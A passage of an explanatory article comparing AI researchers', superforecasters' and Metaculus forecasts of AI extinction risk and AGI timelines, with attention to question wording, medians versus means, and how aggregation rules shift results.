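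To measure the bias that remains, Grace suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 and comparing the results. The test would work best if the larger offer were assigned at random. If non-respondents would have given HLMI by 2047 an average probability of 40%, and more money raised the response rate from 15% to 40%, the respondents' average should fall from 50% to about 44%, which a survey of this size could detect.

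## The probability that AI causes human extinction, asked in different words

AI Impacts also asks researchers how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In 2023, the answers to its main question on this had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A question's wording can change the result far more than the choice between median and mean does. In another study, members of the public put the risk of human extinction at about 5% or about 1 in 15 million, depending on how the researchers asked.

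### Four questions about the worst outcomes

At the end of the 2023 survey, respondents received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them had already answered a broader question, with instructions to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

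| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version: "future AI advances" cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control version: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year version: the general version plus "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

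Some critics noticed that only about a quarter of respondents had answered the 100-year version and concluded that hardly anyone had answered a question about extinction. Grace replies that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions and 97% answered the broader question.

Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the control version of the question should not get a higher probability than the general version. But its mean answer was 3.2 percentage points higher. With samples of this size, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one comparison in 100, and the 2022 means differed in the same direction (20.5% for the control version, 15.7% for the general one). The control version may get higher answers because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine.

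The mean for the version with a 100-year limit is only 1.8 points below that of the general version, a difference that chance could explain. Either researchers expect nearly all the risk to fall within the next century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

The answers to the broader question are harder to reconcile with the rest. An "extremely bad" impact includes extinction, other disasters and, presumably, most kinds of permanent disempowerment. The question also assumes that HLMI will exist, which should, if anything, raise the probability. Yet the mean answer was 9.0%, compared with 16.6% across the three narrower versions, which largely the same people answered. The format may have lowered the figure, because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, including good ones. Some respondents may also think that humanity could lose power to AI systems and still live well.

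Grace and colleagues call the answers to the extinction questions mostly consistent and note that they are close to the answers to the broader question. They suggest that respondents mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind as "extremely bad" outcomes. The medians fit this interpretation, but the means fit it less well.

Answers to the broader question and the general version also changed differently between 2022 and 2023. For the broader question, the mean probability of an extremely bad impact fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general version rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could therefore report that researchers had become less worried or that nothing had changed, depending on which result they used. The median for the broader question was 5% in both years, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the same figure for 2016. It also reports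 that Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% with a similar but not identical question.

### What the median and the mean support

A minority of very high answers raises the mean to three times the median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general version of the question range from 0% to 70%.

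The real answers follow much the same pattern as these ten invented ones: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. The two highest answers contribute 12 points of that mean, and the six lowest together contribute 1.3 points.

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, so it would be wrong to say that AI researchers generally dismiss it. Grace uses the figure this way, to show how many people hold a view. The median isn't the group's combined probability, because it would stay the same if the answers above it were higher.

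The mean reflects the high answers, so it suits a reader who wants to weigh the possible harm. But it depends heavily on a few people's answers. If the two most worried respondents in the example had overstated the risk by a factor of two, the corrected mean would be 10.3%.

Grace suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but notes that this doesn't affect the median and barely affects the mean. It would affect the geometric mean of odds far more, because that measure is very sensitive to answers near zero.

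The median has a different weakness in comparisons between years. For the general version in the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median had doubled in a year, while the mean had risen by about two points.

People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers lie between 5% and 10%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering at least 10% passes half. In 2024 that share was 51% across the three versions combined. In 2023 it ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% depending on the version, which puts the combined share between about 44% and 48%. So a change in the answers of a few people in every hundred was enough to double the median.

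The combined mean rose 1.6 points, from 16.6% to 18.2%, with 1,489 people answering in 2024. If opinions were as spread out as in 2023 and the three versions had similar shares of respondents, the margin of error on that change is about 1.5 points, so the rise is only just distinguishable from chance.

Comparing the figures for more worried respondents would be a worse mistake, because they come from different questions. Portfolio reports that 26% of the 2024 respondents gave a probability of at least 25% on the three narrower versions. The 2023 paper reports that one in ten did so on the question that divided 100% among five outcomes. On the general version in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the interquartile range was 19 points, so the upper quartile was between 19% and 24%. Up to a quarter of respondents to that version could therefore have given 25% or more in 2023 as well.

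### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

None of these questions is about extinction alone. Two forecasters could both answer 10% even if one gives a 1% chance to AI killing everyone and a 9% chance to people surviving with no say over their future, while the other gives a 10% chance to extinction and no chance to disempowerment without extinction.

Grace says the survey team chose the broader wording deliberately because they were interested in any outcome that effectively ends humanity's future, whether or not every person dies. She acknowledges that this leaves the probability of literal extinction unknown, but sees some evidence that extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Some respondents described other kinds of catastrophe in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about problems other than extinction. This evidence is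 weak, because someone can worry more about other problems and still have extinction in mind when answering this question.

Summaries often drop the second half of the wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the 100-year result as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk". Grace and colleagues also use this shorthand, in a section on how likely AI is to cause human extinction and in the caption of the results table.

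Extinction can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment. If the same respondents had been asked about extinction alone within 100 years and had answered consistently, their mean could therefore have been anywhere from zero to 14.4%. A forecast of extinction alone can be compared with the 14.4% only as an upper limit.

Asking people what worries them most can give a very different impression. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, because a researcher can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which she may regard as certain.

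### A percentage or odds

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the risk of human extinction lower than subject experts did. The institute also surveyed members of the public, whom it and Bridget Williams describe as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. The tournament's 2023 report, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, includes an experiment on how to ask the public about extinction.

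When people stated a percentage, their median answer was about 5%. In the other version, the researchers listed the odds of unrelated rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for a probability in the form "1 in X". The median was about 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the second answer is 750,000 times smaller.

The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer at the same time. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers disagreed about which mattered more. One argued that people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections, so the form alone suggests how big the number should be. Another expected the examples to matter more and proposed testing this by giving some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds,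 such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

AI Impacts asked researchers for percentages and gave no such examples. The researchers' median answer to the general version of the question in 2023 was also 5%, so asking for odds might have produced a far lower figure.

Grace thinks this is unlikely. She argues that people who believe the chance is 0.0001% and feel they should enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would also be hard to interpret the many answers of 10% and 50%. In October 2025 she wrote that, to her knowledge, the effect had been observed only once. She adds that if thinking about rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about the subject should give lower numbers, because they would have come across such comparisons. In the survey, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human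 machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers.

Her point about whole numbers addresses only one version of the objection, that respondents have a tiny probability in mind and round it badly. Many respondents may have no number in mind until they see the question, and on a scale from 0% to 100%, 5% is an easy way to say "unlikely but worth worrying about". The public's median was also 5% when they gave percentages, which rounding up from one in a million can't explain either, yet their answer was far lower when the question used odds.

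The evidence from people who had thought more about the subject is stronger because it concerns AI researchers themselves, but it isn't decisive. Worry may have led some of them to think more about the subject, and nobody checked whether they had considered comparisons with lightning or lotteries.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker in the tournament than among the public, because most of the tournament's experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more practised with probabilities. The first reason applies less well to the AI Impacts sample, in which only 10.3% said they had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Another commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the researchers' median only a thousandfold,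 it would fall from 5% to 1 in 20,000.

AI Impacts could test this on its own respondents, since it already assigns different versions of its questions at random. It could give one group the odds version and another the usual percentage question, then compare the medians. A few hundred people would be plenty to detect a thousandfold drop. The comparison wouldn't show whether the lower numbers are more reliable, which Grace says is a separate question.

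### The same question put to other respondents

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the general version of the question, word for word. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. These answers can't be counted as a second panel that agrees with the researchers, because the models' training data may have included the question and published answers to it, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk considers it unlikely that the answers are independent judgements.

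People at a public lecture gave much higher figures. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89. Before the talk, those 89 gave a mean probability of extinction or disempowerment of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers in 2023.

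Kestin and Soares give five likely reasons for the gap. The audience chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and few of them were AI researchers. The lecture took place more than two years after the AI Impacts survey, and AI systems had improved a great deal by then. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They also had to choose one of seven ranges instead of entering a number.

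The added assumption could explain much of the gap. A respondent might give catastrophe a 50% chance if companies proceed unimpeded and a 10% chance if governments step in, and think the two situations equally likely. That person would answer 50% to the Harvard question and 30% to the AI Impacts question.

Converting the ranges to single numbers matters much less. Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range, so "under 5%" became 2.5% and "5–20%" became 12.5%. This raises the mean of the ten invented answers above from 16.3% to between 18% and 20%, depending on which range the 20% answer falls in. The choice of ranges may also have influenced people's answers. Only one of the seven covered everything below 5%, while five covered probabilities above 20%. The middle option was "roughly a coin flip", which a person with no firm view might well choose.

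No one can work out how much each difference contributed, because they all occurred together. The 50.5% can be compared with the same people's mean answer after the event, which was 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved to a higher range, 6 to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range. Kestin and Soares caution that people who had just heard the case for danger may have felt some pressure to raise their answers. People who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their answers by an average of 12 points. Of the ten self-described experts, two moved to a lower range and none moved to a higher one.

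## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: experts and superforecasters on identical questions

The gap between the Harvard audience and the AI researchers had several possible causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a cleaner comparison because, between June and October 2022, superforecasters and subject experts answered the same questions about threats to humanity. The median AI specialist gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%.

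### Who took part and what they did

Williams counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some of the institute's other posts, including Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, swap the two numbers. But 88 superforecasters answered the question about AI and extinction, so Williams's numbers must be correct.

The tournament had four stages, none of which required participants to agree. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that they next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate, after which everyone again submitted an individual forecast. In the fourth stage, teams could also read a summary of another team's discussion.

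Rewarding people for correctly forecasting extinction wouldn't work, because no one would be alive to receive the reward. The institute instead rewarded participants for accurate forecasts about the nearer future and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions about dates after 2030, it scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers.

The two groups differed in more than expertise. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, which cite the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. One commenter suspects that experts who join and finish such an unusual project are more open than their colleagues to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. Peter McCluskey,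 a superforecaster whose account is quoted at length in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

The tournament therefore compares different people's answers to the same question, but it can't show that knowing more about AI makes people more worried.

### The gap with wording and date held fixed

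The median expert put the probability of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Their figures for a catastrophe, which the tournament defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, were 20% and 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups' forecasts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points.

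The figures on AI come from Hadshar's two posts. "AI specialists" here means only the experts whose field was AI.

| Question | Superforecasters (number answering) | AI specialists (number answering) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% (88) | 0.02% (29) |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 0.03% (88) | 1.1% (29) |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (88) | 3% (29) |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% (88) | 12% (30) |
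| 50% date for advanced AI | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (9) |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 46% (5) |

The tournament defined extinction as a world population below 5,000. AI Impacts' question also covered permanent disempowerment, so the median of 5% among the researchers it surveyed doesn't show that they were more worried than the tournament's AI specialists.

The gap between the specialists' and superforecasters' figures for extinction shrinks at later dates when measured as a ratio, but grows when measured in percentage points. The specialists' figure was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100, while the difference rose from 0.02 to 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

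In the tournament, advanced AI meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to identify it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. Participants gave the years by which they saw a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of such a system. The superforecasters' median answers were 2035, 2060 and 2120, and the specialists' were 2029, 2046 and 2100. Each group's median 50% date falls well within the other group's 5% to 95% range.

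A median from only nine people is imprecise. If the nine were a random draw from all such specialists, a 95% margin of error would run roughly from their second-earliest answer to their second-latest. With five people, as on the AGI question, there is a 1-in-16 chance that all of them fall on the same side of the wider group's median. The 23 or 24 experts from all fields who gave a date also had a median of 2046, which is mildly reassuring, although they include the nine.

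### The same people, asked in other words

After the tournament, participants estimated the probability of AGI by 2070 in a follow-up survey, without team discussion or rewards for accuracy. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Interpolating linearly between the 2050 and 2100 answers to the tournament's question about Bostrom gives a rough 2070 figure to compare with the survey's.

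| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2070 (estimated) | AGI by 2070, asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 43% | 13% |
| Experts from all fields | about 62% | 25% |

The answers differ by 12 to 19 points between the two groups and by 30 to 37 points between the two questions. Part of the difference between questions is reasonable, since Bostrom might announce AGI before machines can replace all labour cheaply, and more people answered the follow-up than the tournament question. But ChatGPT launched during the follow-up, which should, if anything, have raised the later answers.

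Some of the answers were inconsistent. In the follow-up, the 23 AI specialists gave a median 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a median 5% chance that this would happen by 2100. If every specialist had been consistent, the second median could not have been lower. Using the same wording for both groups makes their answers comparable but does not ensure that either group's opinion is stable.

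Hadshar also reports that when told to assume AGI by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction caused by AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. But the follow-up question, as she quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without naming a cause, and the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause were already 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Most of the apparent rise may have come from asking about every cause instead of only AI, rather than from assuming AGI.

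The groups can be compared despite this problem, because both answered the same follow-up question. When both assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the specialists' figure was still six times the superforecasters', so their disagreement can't be only about when AGI will arrive.

### What discussion should do, and how it goes wrong

People in a discussion can find out how far their evidence overlaps by telling one another what they know, which the formulas for combining forecasts can't measure. Discussion can also expose a misread question or an arithmetic error that averaging would leave in.

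Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get these benefits without the drawbacks of a meeting. Participants answer anonymously in rounds. Between rounds, a facilitator usually sends everyone the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and participants whose answers are far from the median often have to explain why. After two to four rounds, the facilitator reports the final median.

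Later versions loosen the procedure. In a real-time Delphi, participants work online and see the summary change as others answer. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) doesn't aim for consensus. Each person makes a private estimate, discusses the evidence with the group, and then makes a second private estimate. The analyst averages the second estimates.

However, people may move towards the median simply because it is the median. Suppose the facilitator reports the median of the five invented forecasts (2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%), nobody offers any evidence, and everyone moves halfway towards 10%. The forecasts become 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. The spread has halved and the mean has fallen from 21.4% to 15.7%, even though the group has learned nothing new about the question.

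Forecasts can also converge because people drop out. If the person who said 60% tires of defending it and leaves, the highest remaining forecast is 30% and the mean is 11.8%, though nobody has changed their mind. In late 2025, 272 experts rated AI risks over three Delphi rounds. A narrower spread in their final ratings would be hard to interpret without knowing why people changed their ratings and who had left.

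The 2022 tournament was closer to the IDEA protocol than to a classic Delphi. People argued in writing, mostly under anonymous usernames, and kept their own forecasts. Rewards for persuading others gave them a reason to make their best arguments.

### Four months with little convergence

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

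Hadshar reports that the superforecasters did converge over the tournament, with the standard deviation falling by 38% for their dates for advanced AI and by 42% for their answers about Bostrom and AGI. Among AI specialists, the standard deviation rose by 35% on the first question and roughly tripled on the second. Only five specialists answered, so one changed answer could account for the tripling. If five people say 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55%, and the first drops to 10%, the standard deviation more than triples. The superforecasters' convergence is better supported, though it could reflect shared evidence or just a tendency to follow the group.

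Karger and colleagues argue that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed. That is easier to do when it will be decades before any outcome can prove them wrong. They point out that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long range.

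McCluskey, who took part, thought the arguments were spread too thinly over 59 questions. The organisers asked each person to focus on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the usual hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

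In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh in their mind. Another had never known a comment thread to change minds the way a good conversation does. These complaints make the result less surprising. They also mean that the tournament tested only one form of discussion, a slow written exchange.

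Because the groups' forecasts stayed apart, a single median for all participants would depend on how many people the organisers recruited from each group. Three times as many superforecasters as AI specialists answered the AI extinction question, so a pooled median would lie much closer to the superforecasters' 0.38%. The institute avoided this by publishing each group's results separately.

### The first scores

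In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions whose outcomes were known by the middle of that year, which covered AI, weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

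Individual forecasters did not beat two crude rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. With that improvement, there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

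This parity does not hold for AI. For four AI questions, the institute reports the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
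| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the same advance in language models. If they count as a single piece of evidence, the ratio is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts understood AI better, or perhaps they expected faster technological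 change in general and AI happened to be the field where it occurred.

### Scorings from other forecasts

Other evidence makes chance a less likely explanation for the superforecasters' weakness on AI. Sarma and colleagues review an experiment by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

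Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15 hard problems, so 33% meant solving five. The small number of problems makes the jump noisier than it looks, but it still came about five years ahead of the median forecast.

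The same report finds that experts and superforecasters on LEAP gave similar forecasts on most questions. Where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress.

Todd (October 2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. For instance, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

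Some expert forecasts in Todd's comparison were very far off. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem in about 2054. He says an AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though confirmation could take years.

Todd is a LEAP member and picked the forecasts himself, so his ranking is weaker evidence than scores on a list fixed in advance. He also says most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on output and employment. The case against superforecasters is strongest for AI capabilities and doesn't clearly extend to every effect AI might have on the world.

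### Whether these scores bear on 2100

The experts gave more probability than the superforecasters to the AI progress that occurred, which is the obvious argument in their favor. It is also a serious argument against the view that the risk is low because AI will stay weak. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement about AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

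But someone who forecasts benchmarks accurately can still be wrong about extinction. The sixfold gap remained when both groups assumed AGI, so much of the dispute is about what such systems would do and whether people could stop them, which benchmark results can't settle.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether participants with better short-run scores gave higher or lower risks for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is some evidence, though not strong, against using the scores to decide which side is right. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, and if worried participants made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, as Karger and colleagues found, their answers to short-range questions would be hard to distinguish from anyone else's.

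Superforecasters have the better-documented record, but mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or so. A second argument in their favour is that participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates. Among AI specialists in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI specialists, but only five specialists were in that group. Hadshar adds that superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' answers.

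Not all skilled forecasters agree with the tournament's superforecasters. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters had given it 1%. The two groups used different definitions, and Samotsvety answered after the launch of ChatGPT, so not all of the 30-point gap can be counted as disagreement. Still, the 1% figure does not represent what good forecasters in general believed.

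The choice between the groups affects a reader's own estimate less than one might expect from the argument over it. Trusting both equally puts AI extinction by 2100 at about 1.7%, the average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Letting the AI scores count fully would weight the experts 4 to 1 and raise the estimate to 2.5%. A weight of 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 3%. A reader whose estimate is far outside that range needs a reason from outside the tournament.

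Waiting won't help much either, because humanity's survival to 2100 is only 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast of 0.38% as under the specialists' 3%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned before the tournament that slow feedback and the lack of good stand-ins for long-run outcomes make such contests poorly suited to questions about extinction.

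The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists by then, and the five AI specialists gave 9%. The result will favour the specialists by nine to one if he has, and the superforecasters by about 1.09 to one if he hasn't.

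## Metaculus and prediction markets: a moving crowd and a fixed resolution text

The forecasts in the 2022 tournament stopped changing when it ended that October, but the AGI dates on Metaculus, an open platform, can change any day. The text used to judge whether AGI has arrived changes far less. One of Metaculus's two best-known AGI questions opened in January 2020, and its criteria include learning an Atari game and passing a test modelled on a chatbot contest last held in 2019.

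### From sliders to a community date

On a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability curve. According to Metaculus's documentation, one slider moves the most likely date and others change the shape of the curve around it. A forecaster can combine up to five curves and choose how much each counts. Someone who thinks current methods will probably be enough might put 60% on a narrow curve around 2029 and 40% on a much wider one around 2045.

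Metaculus forecasters draw their own probability curves, which avoids two problems with surveys. No analyst has to fit a curve to three answers, and people who think the event will never happen can put probability beyond the end of the question's range. But later forecasts are not independent of earlier ones, because forecasters can see the community's curve while they draw their own, unless they choose to hide it. Metaculus hides it from everyone only for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts don't influence the rest.

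Metaculus displays a figure called the Community Prediction, which uses only each person's latest forecast. It ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. On a yes-or-no question, it takes the weighted median of the probabilities. On a date question, it averages the forecasters' cumulative probability curves with the same weights and reports the date when the average reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues used the same rule for dates in their survey, but without the recency weights.

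The weights heavily favour recent forecasts. If a question had 1,700 standing forecasts, the newest 56 would hold about half the weight and the newest 200 more than nine tenths. The number of forecasters shown beside a question can therefore be much larger than the number who substantially affect its date.

A forecaster's record doesn't affect the Community Prediction. Metaculus used to calculate a second figure that weighted people by past accuracy, but retired it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, the second figure was only slightly more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

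Automated forecasters don't count either, unless a user chooses to include them. This choice matters more now that they have improved. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. But the contest's questions resolved within months, so the result is weak evidence about whether the same systems would give better dates for AGI.

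### How the date moves when nobody changes their mind

Metaculus gives an example of how a withdrawal can change the Community Prediction. On a yes-or-no question, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the Community Prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%, halfway between the two remaining forecasts.

The effect can be larger on a date question. Suppose the invented researchers Ines, Karl and Wen enter their curves on Metaculus in 2026, and their 50% dates are still 2043, 2076 and 2110.

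| Standing forecasts, oldest first | Weights | Community date |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, Karl, Wen | 22%, 33%, 45% | 2077 |
| Karl, Wen, Ines (after Ines confirms her forecast) | 22%, 33%, 45% | 2060 |
| Karl, Wen (after Ines withdraws) | 40%, 60% | 2094 |

Ines can move the date 17 years earlier by confirming a forecast she hasn't changed, or 17 years later by leaving. No single person has this much influence in a crowd of hundreds, but a few dozen people acting at about the same time can have a similar effect.

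Metaculus encourages forecasters to confirm their old forecasts. Its *Now you can reaffirm your predictions* says this should improve the combined figure, which seems right if people look at the evidence again before they click. The risk is a continuous form of non-response bias. If people who expect AGI soon visit AGI questions more often than people who don't, their forecasts will usually be the newest and will count for more in the combined figure.

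By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. The question about weakly general AI opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200, so the default period is 18 years. A forecast from 2020 that was never renewed would stay in the average until 2038, although its weight would be very small by then if many people had forecast since.

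### The two AGI questions, item by item

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), called the weak question below, is the easier of the two questions. The strong question asks about the "first general AI system". The table gives the weak question's criteria as reproduced in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), and the strong question's criteria as they stood in March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

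| | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Human standard | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of understanding what pronouns refer to | 90% on average on a set of questions from many fields |
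| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Interview-level programming problems, counting only the first answer |
| Games or physical work | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with under 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions |

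Both questions require a single unified system to meet every criterion on the list, so the date depends on the criterion that takes longest to meet. If a system had an 80% chance of meeting each of four criteria by some year, and the four were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be 41%. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the real figure would be higher, but it can't exceed the chance of meeting the hardest criterion.

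Despite the names, a system could meet the strong criteria without meeting the weak ones. For example, it could assemble the car and pass the longer Turing test without ever being given the Atari game. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mixed items from the two lists in its definition of advanced AI, so its dates are not forecasts for either question.

Metaculus' "weakly general AI" question began as *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, with the same four criteria. A chart of its forecasts that starts in early 2020 therefore tracks the same event throughout, even though the question's name changed.

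The limit on SAT exams remained after that change of title. It restricts how developers train a system, not what the system can do, and a company that trains on much of the public web would struggle to prove that it had met the limit. Dropping it could therefore bring the date forward without any improvement in AI.

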